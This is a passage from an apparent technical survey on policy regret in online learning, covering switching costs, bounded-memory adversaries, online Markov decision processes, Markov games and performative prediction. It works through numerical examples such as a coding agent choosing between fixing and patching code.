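The current action x_t does not appear on the right-hand side, so both actions have the same loss in every round. Seeing both losses gives the learner no more information than bandit feedback, so the T^(2/3) lower bound carries over.

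For a memory of one round with full information, the best achievable rate was still known only to lie between √T and T^(2/3). *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) closed this gap by showing that the rate is again T^(2/3). Its construction also postpones the underlying loss by one round but charges for a switch immediately, which reduces the memory to one. The learner can now see a difference in loss between its two current actions, but that difference is only the switching charge, which it already knew.

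The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret for a fixed number of actions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Environment | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of one round | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Any longer fixed memory | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Feng and Loh also study feedback that falls between the two columns, such as an action that reveals every loss but may incur a high loss of its own. A company might occasionally send a question to an expensive panel that scores all the possible answers. If past actions affect losses only through switching costs, a learner that takes the revealing action in about T^(2/3) randomly chosen rounds, or 10,000 in a million, can keep its regret to order T^(2/3). Against a general adversary with bounded memory,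 their upper bound is T^(3/4), and they leave open whether it can be improved.

### Environments that permit faster rates

The lower bounds need losses that vary over time in a way that hides the better action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that regret with switching costs and bandit feedback falls almost to √T if each round's losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Their algorithm works in stages of increasing length. In each stage it takes every remaining action for one unbroken stretch, then discards those whose average loss is clearly too high. For a million rounds, the first four stages last about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 rounds, and the fifth takes up the rest. With two actions, the algorithm switches at most ten times. The random walk forced about 10,000 switches because each loss depended on the ones before it.

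A fixed distribution is a strong assumption for a deployed system, whose users and tasks change. *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (Amir, Azov and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that benefits from steady conditions without relying on them. It starts without blocks and counts its switches, since it cannot observe its regret directly. If one action is consistently better by some gap Δ, the algorithm soon settles on it, and its regret including switching costs is of order (log T)/Δ². With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 before constants, compared with 10,000 in the worst case. If the algorithm switches too many times, about 12,600 in this example, it changes permanently to blocks of about 80 rounds, which keeps the regret to order T^(2/3) against any oblivious adversary.

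The faster rate of Amir and colleagues allows losses to depend on past actions, provided the gap between the actions stays the same. However, their measure is external regret plus switching charges, which equals policy regret only if the switching charge is the sole effect of past actions. The patch example meets the condition on the gap, but external regret favours the patch there.

#### A reaction that follows a fixed rule

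Learning is also easier if the environment's reaction doesn't change over time. In *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, Malik, Li and Singh (2022) study a setting where an action's average loss is an unknown but fixed function of the number of times the learner took it in the last m rounds, including the current one. For example, a viewer's interest in a type of video may depend on how many videos of that type a website has recently recommended.

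They compare the learner with every possible sequence of actions, not only constant ones. The difference matters in their example with two actions and a window of two rounds. An action has a loss of 0 if the learner took it once in the window and 1 if it took it twice. A learner that always repeats the same action has a total loss of T − 1 over T rounds, but its policy regret against constant actions is zero because the other constant action does equally badly. Alternating between the two actions would have given a total loss of 0. Policy regret accounts for how the environment would have reacted to each comparator, but it can still be zero for a learner that does badly if every comparator in the class does badly too.

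A fixed rule with a short memory does not guarantee good performance against all sequences. Malik and colleagues describe a rule that works like a combination lock, in which one action has zero loss only after an exact sequence of m − 1 earlier actions. Finding the sequence takes about 2^m rounds, roughly a million if m is 20. When losses depend only on tallies of recent actions, such locks are impossible because the order of the actions doesn't matter. With K actions, there are only mK unknown averages to estimate. For ten actions and a window of ten rounds, that is 100 numbers, compared with ten billion possible ten-round histories. Malik and colleagues achieve regret of order mK√T against all sequences, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can do better than √(mKT).

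Apart from its first round, the patch example is a tallying bandit with a window of two. The coding agent has only four losses to learn, those of a fix and of a patch, each after a fix or after a patch. If the losses have no noise, it can find all four with the sequence fix, fix, patch, patch, fix. Its total loss over those five rounds is 2.3, compared with 1.5 for fixing throughout. It can then calculate that the average loss per round is 0.3 for always fixing, 0.5 for alternating and 0.7 for always patching.

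Arora's √T result from 2026 also assumes a fixed rule: the opponent always applies the same response function to the learner's last m policies. Once the learner has kept a policy for m episodes, the response stays the same until the policy changes. The result therefore doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which use losses that vary over time.

#### Actions that can change gradually

The lower bounds also assume the learner chooses from a list of separate actions. If it can choose from a continuous range, it can adjust its behaviour in small steps, so its recent actions are nearly the same. Anava, Hazan and Mannor used this idea in 2015 to obtain regret of order √T for convex losses with memory. A loss is convex if an action halfway between two others never has a loss above the average of their two losses.

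Suppose the coding agent chooses a probability of patching in each round, p_t. Its expected loss is then

0.3 − 0.1p_t + 0.5p_{t−1}

If the agent kept the same probability p of patching throughout, it would lose 0.3 + 0.4p per round after the first. Gradient descent on this expression lowers p in every round. Starting from 1/2, with a step size of 1/√1,000, the agent stops patching after about 40 rounds. It makes about ten patches in all, which gives a policy regret of about 4.

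The general argument has two parts. First, gradient descent has external regret of order √T on the losses the learner would have incurred by holding each action constant. Second, with a step size of order 1/√T, the learner's last few actions hardly differ, so its actual loss stays close to that constant-action loss. Over a million rounds, with actions between 0 and 1, slopes of at most 1 and a memory of one round, each part adds at most 1,000 to the regret. The total of 2,000 is far below the 43,000 for EXP3 in blocks.

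However, the learner must know the slope of the constant-action loss, which is +0.4. Ordinary full-information feedback shows only how the loss in the current round varies with p_t, and that slope is −0.1. A learner that followed it would eventually patch every time. To get the faster rate, the learner must therefore take small steps and also know how its past actions affect its present loss.

### How often to change a deployed model

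If the actions are versions of a model, the block length is how long an operator keeps one version before reconsidering it. Let λ be the switching cost, measured in units of the largest possible loss in one round. Amir and colleagues use blocks of length λ^(2/3)K^(−1/3)T^(1/3). With two versions and a million queries, this is about 80 queries if a switch is as bad as one useless answer (λ = 1). If testing and confused users make a switch as bad as 100 useless answers (λ = 100), the length is about 1,700 queries, which leaves fewer than 600 occasions to change version. With eight times as many queries, the blocks should be twice as long and four times as numerous.

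Fewer changes make it harder to keep up with an environment that varies. Dekel and colleagues prove a trade-off for bandit algorithms, even when changes are free. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an algorithm that makes at most S switches cannot guarantee a regret much below T/√S:

| Changes in a million rounds | Lowest order of regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
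| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

EXP3's regret of order √T is only possible because the algorithm may switch in a large share of the rounds.

A learner can make small changes more freely than large ones if they cost less. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Metric Movement Costs*, Koren, Livni and Mansour (2018) let the cost of a switch depend on the distance between the two actions. Suppose a company has 1,000 settings of a model, and any switch between them costs 1. Over a million rounds, the minimum regret is of order 100,000. If the settings instead lie evenly along a line, like a threshold for refusing requests, and a switch costs only the distance moved, they obtain a rate of about 32,000, the same order as with no switching costs.

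Users' slow adjustment limits the operator more than switching costs do. Suppose a company compares two versions of its model for a year, and users take a week to adjust to each change. If the company reconsiders its choice once a month, it makes 12 decisions. EXP3's bound for 12 decisions between two actions is 5.8, or 0.48 per decision. The week of adjustment each month adds at most 0.23, so the bound on policy regret is about 0.71 per round. Even a model that failed every time would lose only 1 per round. More traffic doesn't improve this bound, because the year still contains only 12 decisions. If one version is reliably better, a few long trials can be enough to identify it, as in the algorithm that switches at most ten times. But the operator would need evidence that conditions are steady, which the regret bound does not provide.

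## Environments with a state: online Markov decision processes

A memory bound describes some simple environments badly. Suppose, as in an earlier version of the patch example, that each patch adds 0.001 to every later loss, up to a ceiling of 0.5. The loss in round 1,000 can then depend on what the agent did in round 1, so the memory bound would have to cover the whole run. Yet the loss depends on the past only through the number of patches so far. We call such a summary of the past a state. Given the state and the current action, the earlier history affects neither the loss nor the next state.

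A memory of m rounds is a special case in which the state is the list of the last m actions. With two actions and m = 10, that list has 1,024 possible values. The count of patches depends on every action since the first round, but it has only 501 values that differ in their effect.

An online Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The transition probabilities stay fixed, but the loss function ℓ_t(s, a) may change arbitrarily from round to round. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the example of a shop manager who decides how much stock to order. The state is the stock in hand. The manager can model how customers deplete the stock, while prices and storage costs change for outside reasons.

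In the patch example, the two states are clean code and messy code, and the code starts clean. A fix leaves it clean, and a patch leaves it messy. In clean code, fixing has a loss of 0.3 and patching has a loss of 0.2. In messy code, fixing has a loss of 0.8 and patching has a loss of 0.7.

### Policies as comparators

The comparators are now policies that choose an action for each state. With S states and A actions there are A^S deterministic ones, which makes four in the patch example:

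| Policy | Long-run loss per round |
|---|---|
| Always fix | 0.3 |
| Always patch | 0.7 |
| Patch clean code, fix messy code | 0.5 |
| Fix clean code, patch messy code | 0.3 from a clean start, 0.7 from a messy one |

The first two rows are the constant actions, so a learner that does well against all policies also does well against constant actions. Comparing against the larger class doesn't help here, because always fixing is already the best policy. It helps a great deal in the two-action problem of Malik and colleagues, where only alternating avoids losses. If the state is the previous action, the larger class includes the policy "take the other action", which produces the best sequence.

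Even-Dar and colleagues score each comparator on the states it would have reached had it been followed from the start. The regret they define is therefore policy regret, provided past actions affect losses only through the state.

Policy regret can grow linearly even when the environment has few states. The adversary that bases every loss on the learner's first action forces this with only two states after round one, "harmful start" and "harmless start". The positive results also assume that the effect of the starting state gradually fades.

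### The performance difference lemma

To choose well, a learner has to know how each action affects later losses. The performance difference lemma expresses the difference in expected loss between two policies as a sum of these effects, with one term for each action.

For now, the loss function ℓ is fixed. Let L(π) be the long-run average loss of policy π, and d_π(s) the long-run share of rounds that π spends in state s. Define Q_π(s, a) as the expected sum of (loss − L(π)) over all future rounds if the agent starts in state s, takes action a once, and then follows π. It measures how much the starting state and action raise or lower the agent's total loss relative to π's average. V_π(s) is the same quantity when π also chooses the first action.

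The lemma is

L(π′) − L(π) = Σ_s d_π′(s) [Q_π(s, π′) − V_π(s)]

where Q_π(s, π′) means that π′ picks the first action and π all the later ones. The bracket is the one-step advantage of π′ over π in state s. Since these are losses, a negative advantage is good.

The proof starts by separating the first round from the rest:

Q_π(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) − L(π) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)

We now average both sides over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The average of ℓ(s, a) is L(π′). If the current state follows the long-run distribution d_π′ and π′ picks the action, then by definition the next state also follows d_π′, so the last term becomes the average of V_π over d_π′. Moving this average to the left-hand side gives the lemma.

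In the patch example, let π be "always patch", with L(π) = 0.7. Its long-run values are:

| State | Fix once, then always patch | Always patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean code | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Messy code | −0.4 | 0 |

The entry −0.4 is the sum of two rounds' differences from the average loss. Fixing messy code has a loss of 0.8, which is 0.1 above the average. The next patch is then applied to clean code and has a loss of 0.2, which is 0.5 below the average. The advantage of a fix is −0.4 in both states, even though its immediate loss is 0.1 higher than a patch's. "Always fix" spends all its time in clean code, so the lemma gives L(fix) − L(patch) = −0.4, which matches 0.3 − 0.7.

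The same identity underlies an argument for training AI systems online in low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions can do much harm.

### One expert algorithm per state

The obvious algorithm is Hedge with one weight per policy. With 20 states and two actions it would need over a million weights. Even-Dar and colleagues need 40, because their algorithm, MDP-E, runs a separate copy of Hedge in every state:

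1. Give each state a copy of Hedge, with one weight per action.
2. In each round, draw an action from the copy that belongs to the current state. The probabilities in all the states together make up the current policy, π_t.
3. Observe the whole loss function ℓ_t, including the losses in states the agent is not in.
4. Use the known transition probabilities to compute the long-run values Q of π_t under ℓ_t, and give each copy the values for its own state as if they were losses.

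Each copy makes a local choice, but the values it receives account for the effects of that choice everywhere else.

This works because, by the lemma, the gap in each round between the average losses of π_t and any comparator π is a weighted sum, over states, of how much worse π_t's choice was than π's. The comparator's weights d_π(s) are the same in every round, so the learner's total regret is a weighted average of the copies' regrets. If no copy has regret above R, neither does the whole policy. This bound does not depend on the number of states, whereas the bound for Hedge over all policies would grow with √S.

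In the patch example, the long-run value of fixing is 0.4 lower than that of patching in both states throughout the run. Over 1,000 rounds with the learning rate used earlier, MDP-E makes about 47 patches and has a policy regret of about 19. Plain Hedge made 820 patches and had a policy regret of 328. MDP-E with a single state is the same algorithm as plain Hedge, so a designer who overlooked the difference between clean and messy code would end up running plain Hedge.

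The improvement depends on richer feedback than full information provided in the earlier bounded-memory results. While working in messy code, the agent also learns the loss a fix would have incurred in clean code, and it knows how its actions change the code. This is why √T regret is possible here, despite Feng and Loh's T^(2/3) lower bound.

### Mixing time and slow change

The argument so far treats the agent as if its code were always in the long-run condition that its current policy would produce. In reality, the code reflects the policies of earlier rounds. Even-Dar and colleagues control this error with the mixing time τ. They assume that for every policy and every pair of distributions over states, d and d′,

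‖dP_π − d′P_π‖ ≤ e^(−1/τ) ‖d − d′‖

where dP_π is the distribution one round after d under policy π, and the norm adds up the absolute differences. Any difference in the starting state shrinks by the factor e^(−1/τ) in each round, so after a few multiples of τ the past hardly shows.

The patch example violates this assumption. The policy "fix clean code, patch messy code" keeps the code in its starting state forever, so the effect of that state never fades. The assumption holds if we add some randomness. Suppose each action has its usual effect on the code with probability 0.9 and the opposite effect with probability 0.1. The difference between any two state distributions then shrinks each round to at most 0.8 times its previous size, so τ is about 4.5. With this randomness, always fixing has an average loss of 0.35 per round, and always patching has an average loss of 0.65.

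The mixing time enters the regret bound in three places:

- It limits the long-run values to about 3τ, and Hedge's regret grows with the range of its losses.
- A comparator needs time to settle into its long-run behaviour, which adds a constant of order τ.
- The learner's state lags behind its policy, which adds a term of order τ²√T.

The lag depends on how fast the policy changes. Hedge's probabilities move by at most about √(ln A / t) in round t, so the policy from k rounds ago differs from the current one by at most about k times that amount. Its influence on the present state has faded by a factor of e^(−k/τ). Summing k·e^(−k/τ) over all k gives about τ², so the lag is at most about τ²√(ln A / t). If the learner changed its policy abruptly in every round, the state would never catch up with the policy, and the long-run values would not describe the conditions in which the learner acted.

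The bound on total regret that Even-Dar and colleagues prove is

4τ²√(T ln A) + √(3τT ln A) + 4τ

The second term should grow with τ instead of √τ, because multiplying all losses by a constant multiplies Hedge's worst-case regret by the same constant. The correction matters little when τ is large, because the first term then dominates.

The bound is loose in the randomised patch example. Its first term exceeds the largest possible loss, 1 per round, for about the first 4,500 rounds, and is still 0.067 per round after a million. In the first 1,000 rounds, MDP-E makes about 62 patches and has a regret of about 19.

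The guarantee also requires that the losses don't depend on the states the learner reaches. Even-Dar and colleagues note that an adversary who could react to the learner's trajectory would be too powerful. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) relaxes this requirement for an opponent that chooses the losses with its own low-regret algorithm, and builds on the same lemmas about mixing.

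### When the learner sees only its own loss

Under bandit feedback, the learner can estimate the whole loss function as EXP3 does, except that it divides each observed loss by the probability of having been in that state and taken that action. These estimates have high variance for states the learner seldom visits. If all policies mix quickly and visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, regret of order √T is possible up to logarithmic factors. The first proof, in 2010, gave a weaker bound of order T^(2/3).

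This seems to conflict with the T^(2/3) lower bound of Dekel and colleagues, who point out that their switching-cost problem is an online Markov decision process whose state is the previous action. Dekel and Hazan had already found an algorithm that matches this bound for processes with deterministic transitions.

The two results differ in whether chance ever changes the learner's state. In the switching-cost problem, the learner must incur a switching loss to find out about the other action, while the comparator never switches. If chance instead puts the learner in the other state with probability 0.1 after each round, the comparator incurs a switching loss of 1 about once in ten rounds to return to its action. A learner in the same position can try the other action for one round before returning, with no more switching loss than the comparator. Over a million rounds, the random transitions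 therefore allow about 100,000 such trials without extra switching loss, whereas the random walk required about 10,000 switches.

### Unknown transitions

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it cannot compute long-run values directly. Much of the later work describes a policy by its occupancy measure q, which gives how often the policy takes each action in each state. The average loss is then the sum of q(s, a)ℓ_t(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in q. As *Relax but stay in control* (2013) explains, the problem becomes online linear optimisation, where the learner repeatedly chooses a point in a fixed set in response to changing linear losses.

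The transitions determine which points the set contains. In the original patch example, the code in the long run turns from clean to messy as often as it turns back, so q(clean, patch) must equal q(messy, fix). The alternating policy puts ½ on each of these, and its loss is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. A learner that doesn't know the transitions has to estimate such constraints while it chooses among the points.

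*Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) gives a regret bound for tasks that come in episodes of fixed length and never return to an earlier state within an episode. The losses may change arbitrarily between episodes. For T episodes of L steps, with S states and A actions, the bound is of order LS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 steps, 20 states and two actions, LS√(AT) is about 283,000 over a million episodes, or 0.028 per step.

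However, each episode starts over. If an episode is one conversation with a customer, the model can account for a bad first answer that spoils the rest of the conversation, but not for a customer who comes back the next day with less trust.

### Transitions that change

Fixed transitions are a strong assumption, since users and software change for reasons unrelated to the learner. In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) let an oblivious adversary choose new transition probabilities and losses in every round, and the learner sees both afterwards.

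Low regret is still possible if all the transition rules mix quickly. The algorithm keeps one Hedge weight per policy and scores each policy by the expected loss it would have had on its own sequence of states. The learner seldom changes policy, which gives the state distribution time to adjust. After each round, it keeps its current policy with probability equal to that policy's new weight divided by its old one, and otherwise draws a new policy with probability proportional to the weights. For N policies and T rounds, the chance of a redraw is at most √(ln N / T) per round. With a thousand policies and a million rounds, the expected number of redraws is at most about 2,600. The regret is at most (4 + 2τ²)√(T ln N) + ln N, which for the same N and T and τ = 4.5 is about 116,000, or 0.12 per round.

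Keeping a weight for every policy takes too much computation when the comparator class contains all maps from states to actions, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret in general. They consider a learner that must cross a layered graph from start to finish, where the adversary chooses a new graph and new edge weights each round. An efficient algorithm with low regret for this problem could also efficiently learn parities with noise, which is believed to be computationally hard.

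A parity function picks some of the n bits in a string and outputs whether the number of ones among them is odd. In the noisy parity problem, a learner must do almost as well as the best parity function when some of the labels are wrong. The reduction encodes the strings as graphs, and the last edge on the path has weight 0 or 1 depending on whether the path predicted the label correctly. The best known algorithm for noisy parity takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and cryptographers rely on the problem's difficulty.

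The problem is computationally hard only when an adversary controls both the graphs and the weights. If either is random, efficient algorithms exist. An efficient algorithm also exists when the adversary can use only a few different graphs, and its regret is proportional to the number of graphs.

#### Opponents whose actions the learner cannot see

If the learner doesn't see how the transitions changed, even unlimited computing power is not enough to guarantee low regret. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies Markov games, in which a second player's actions also influence the losses and the next state. The learner observes its path through each episode but not the opponent's actions. To the learner, an opponent who changes strategy looks the same as transition probabilities that change without notice.

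Tian and colleagues show that low external regret against the best response in hindsight is statistically hard to achieve in this setting, since the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with episode length. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid this problem because their learner sees the transition rule after each round, so it can calculate what every policy would have lost. A learner that sees only its own path can't do this for the paths it did not take, and an episode with 20 steps and two actions per step has about a million action sequences.

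Tian and colleagues therefore lower the benchmark to the minimax value of the game, which the learner could secure even against the worst possible opponent. They obtain regret of order K^(2/3) over K episodes. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) improves the rate to √K against arbitrary opponents, for a stronger measure called empirical Nash-value regret. The factor multiplying √K is of order H^(3/2)S√A for episodes of H steps, so the bound no longer grows exponentially.

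The minimax value is a much weaker benchmark. In rock-paper-scissors it is a draw on average, so a player who chooses at random has no regret relative to it, even against someone who always plays rock. A guarantee relative to this value protects the learner from a hostile environment but doesn't require the learner to take advantage of a cooperative one.

### Opponents that respond to the learner's policy

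The benchmarks in these results hold the opponent's behaviour fixed. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora study policy regret instead. The learner commits to a policy before each episode, and the opponent's strategy for that episode may depend on this policy and on earlier ones. They show how strong the assumptions about the opponent must be for a learner to succeed.

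An opponent with unlimited memory can force linear regret, as in games without states. Bounding the opponent's memory prevents this in those games but is not enough here. Even an opponent who ignores the learner may change strategy arbitrarily between episodes, and the learner may then need exponentially many episodes to achieve sublinear regret. For example, with 20 steps that matter and two actions, regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first million, ignoring constants.

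Nguyen-Tang and Arora next require the opponent to be stationary, meaning it always responds to the same recent policies in the same way. Even then, the opponent's response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to another that differs in a single state, so the learner has to try every policy. With five steps, four states and two actions, there are 2^20 deterministic policies, again about a million. Telling the learner the opponent's strategy after each episode doesn't help, since it reveals only the response to the policy the learner used.

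Learning becomes feasible if the opponent is consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that same state and step. In the example, if a consistent opponent responds only to the current policy, the learner has to estimate 40 responses, one for each combination of step, state and action. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain policy regret of order √T against consistent opponents, whether those opponents respond only to the current policy or also to a fixed number of earlier ones.

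With longer memory, the algorithm plays each exploratory policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data, so that the opponent's memory contains only that policy. The bound for this case grows with 1/√d*, where d* is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state and action at a given step. If d* is 1 in 10,000, this factor is 100. Both algorithms search through the full set of policies, so they are slow to run even when they need few episodes.

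Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is plausible for an opponent in a game, because a self-interested player has little reason to respond erratically. It is less plausible for users of an AI model. A user who catches the model in a medical error may stop trusting its legal advice, even though its behaviour on legal questions hasn't changed. The user's reaction in one state then depends on the learner's policy in another, which violates consistency. The results extend to opponents who are only approximately consistent, but with added regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes.

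Arora's 2026 paper replaces consistency with a smoothness condition. If the learner's policy, as inferred from the opponent's own observations, changes only slightly, the opponent's response must also change only slightly. A user's trust could then carry over between topics, provided that small changes in the model never cause large changes in trust. A public scandal over a single answer would violate this condition.

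### What the state would be in deployment

For a coding agent, the state is the code base and anything else its earlier work has changed, such as the test suite and the habits of the people who review its code. For a model that answers customers' questions, the state would include what each customer knows, how much they trust the model and what they have stopped asking. If the company retrains the model on its conversations, the accumulated data are also part of the state. Such a state has far too many possible values for an algorithm that treats each one separately. The regret bound of Even-Dar and colleagues does not depend on the number of states, but their algorithm still needs a copy of Hedge for each state.

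The operator doesn't observe most of this state. Arora's 2026 analysis allows for hidden states, but it assumes that a short run of observations is enough to reveal any difference in how the world responds to the learner. Without such an assumption, the learner could need exponentially many samples. The assumption fits a code base in which tests soon expose damage, but it fits less well with customers who grow dissatisfied without saying so and then cancel.

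Users' slow adjustment is a problem here too. If a customer asks ten questions a day and again takes about a week to adjust, τ is about 70. The main term in the bound of Even-Dar and colleagues then takes about 270 million questions, or more than 70,000 years, to fall below 1 per round, and the bound is uninformative until it does. The randomised patch example suggests that a better analysis might reduce this time enormously, but the existing theorem gives an operator no assurance. If a customer can leave for good, or the system can enter any other unrecoverable state, there is no finite mixing time.

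Finally, the learner's actions may change the transition rules. In the randomised patch example, a fix leaves messy code behind with probability 0.1. Suppose that after months of patches the best maintainers quit, and this probability rises to 0.5. The regret of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues evaluates a comparator on the states its own actions lead to, but holds the sequence of transition rules fixed. Under this measure, "always fix" loses 0.55 per round because the maintainers have already quit. If the learner had always chosen fixes, they would have stayed and the loss would have been 0.35. An agent that always patches loses 0.65, so its measured regret is 0.10 per round and its policy regret is 0.30. To remove this error, the designer would have to make the maintainers part of the state.

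## Retraining on data the model has changed: stable and optimal points

Few operators model the state of their users. Most collect recent data, retrain the model, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this routine in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

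A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying it produces data with a distribution D(θ). The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The map D replaces the state, on the assumption that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the operator deployed before.

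A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose θ is a single number, the loss is −zθ + θ²/2, and the mean of z is 1 + 0.25θ. On data with mean m, the loss is lowest at θ = m. Starting from θ = 0, where the mean is 1, retraining gives 1, then 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328, and converges to 4/3. At θ = 4/3 the mean of z is also 4/3, so the model is stable. The performative risk is −θ + θ²/4, which is lowest at θ = 2.

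| Deployed θ | Mean of z | Expected loss | Lowest loss on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.781 |
| 4/3 | 1.333 | −0.889 | −0.889 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.125 |

Retraining stops at θ = 4/3 because each round minimizes the loss with the mean of z held fixed. Raising θ further increases the loss on the present data, but it also raises the mean of z, which lowers the loss. Up to θ = 2, the second effect is larger.

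### Stability and the two kinds of regret

Deploying 4/3 for 1,000 rounds has an expected loss of −889. No fixed model does better on the data that 4/3 produced, so external regret is zero. Policy regret is 111, because deploying 2 throughout would have given a loss of −1,000. Deploying 2 has zero policy regret but an external regret of 125. A deployed model is thus stable when its external regret is zero and optimal when its policy regret is zero.

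External regret matches stability only if it holds the current round's data fixed. The earlier formula keeps the learner's past actions and replaces the current one. Here the data in a round depend on the current model, so replacing it would also change the data, and external regret would equal policy regret. The match also holds only for expected losses, because a comparator chosen in hindsight can fit the noise in a finite sample. For example, if z has a variance of 1, deploying 4/3 has a total expected external regret of 0.5, however long the run.

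A learner can also have low external regret when no single model is stable. Suppose the outcome z is 0 if the prediction θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is (z − θ)². A learner that retrains on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 and has a loss of 1 in every round. One that retrains on all the data so far predicts 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and its loss approaches 1/4, the lowest performative risk. No single prediction is stable, since even 1/2 produces only ones. But the learner's predictions together produce equal numbers of ones and zeros, and the best fixed prediction for that mixture is 1/2.

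Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general version. If a deterministic online algorithm has sublinear external regret, then a random mixture of the T models it deployed is stable to within the algorithm's regret divided by T, however the data respond to the models. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, can be impossible or computationally intractable. For convex losses, the bound for gradient descent shrinks as 1/√T, so guaranteeing stability to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses methods from algorithmic game theory to reduce that number.

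Farina and Perdomo see their theorem as explaining why ordinary learning algorithms don't set off runaway feedback loops. In the example where the stable point is 4/3 and the optimum is 2, it also explains why those algorithms miss the optimum. On the data that any θ produces, the expected loss of the model 4/3 is lower than that of θ by (θ − 4/3)²/4. A learner with sublinear external regret must therefore stay close to 4/3 in nearly all rounds, and its policy regret grows as T/9.

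### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues state their conditions in terms of three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance one would have to shift the data points.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as θ or z changes.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature that the loss has in θ. A straight line has γ = 0.

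Retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The curvature of the loss then limits the shift in the best model to εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this ratio. In the example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25 (provided θ shifts every z equally), so each retraining cuts the distance to a quarter of what it was.

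Retraining can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. Suppose the loss is zθ, which has no curvature, z = εθ, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. Retraining then moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1, so it alternates between the two forever, however small ε is.

Every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal point, where L_z is the most the loss can change per unit change in z. If θ lies between 0 and 2, L_z is 2 and the bound is 1, while the actual distance is 2/3.

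Retraining can converge to a stable point that is far from optimal. Suppose the mean of z is 1 + 0.6θ, and θ may be anything from 0 to 10. Retraining still converges, now to 2.5, with an expected loss of −3.1. The optimum is θ = 10, with a loss of −20, and the bound on the distance between the two points is 12, wider than the whole range. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore minimises the performative risk directly and identifies conditions under which that risk is convex, so that standard optimisation methods can find its minimum. In the example, the risk is convex as long as the feedback coefficient is at most 0.5, whereas retraining converges for any coefficient between 0 and 1.

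Retraining can still be useful when feedback is stronger. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a website that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time then equals a stable signal, such as the video's quality, plus a feedback coefficient times the prediction. With a coefficient of 2, plain retraining diverges. Adding a penalty on large predictions with a weight of 4 makes the predictions converge to a third of the stable signal, which still ranks the videos by quality.

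However, the ranking is reliable only if prominence affects all videos equally. With the same penalty, the prediction for a video with a signal of 1 and a feedback coefficient of 1 converges to 0.25, while the prediction for a video with a signal of 0.9 and a coefficient of 3 converges to 0.45. The worse video therefore ranks higher.

### Finding the optimum by deploying models

To find the optimal model, a learner has to work out how the data would change under models it has not deployed. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, define performative regret as the difference between PR(θ_t) and the lowest performative risk, summed over rounds. This is policy regret against fixed models when the environment reacts immediately and by a fixed rule.

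Deploying a model produces data as well as a loss value. Because the operator knows the loss function, it can calculate any other model's loss on the same data, and is uncertain only about how the data would shift if that model were deployed. Treating each model as an action in a bandit problem and recording only its loss would ignore this information.

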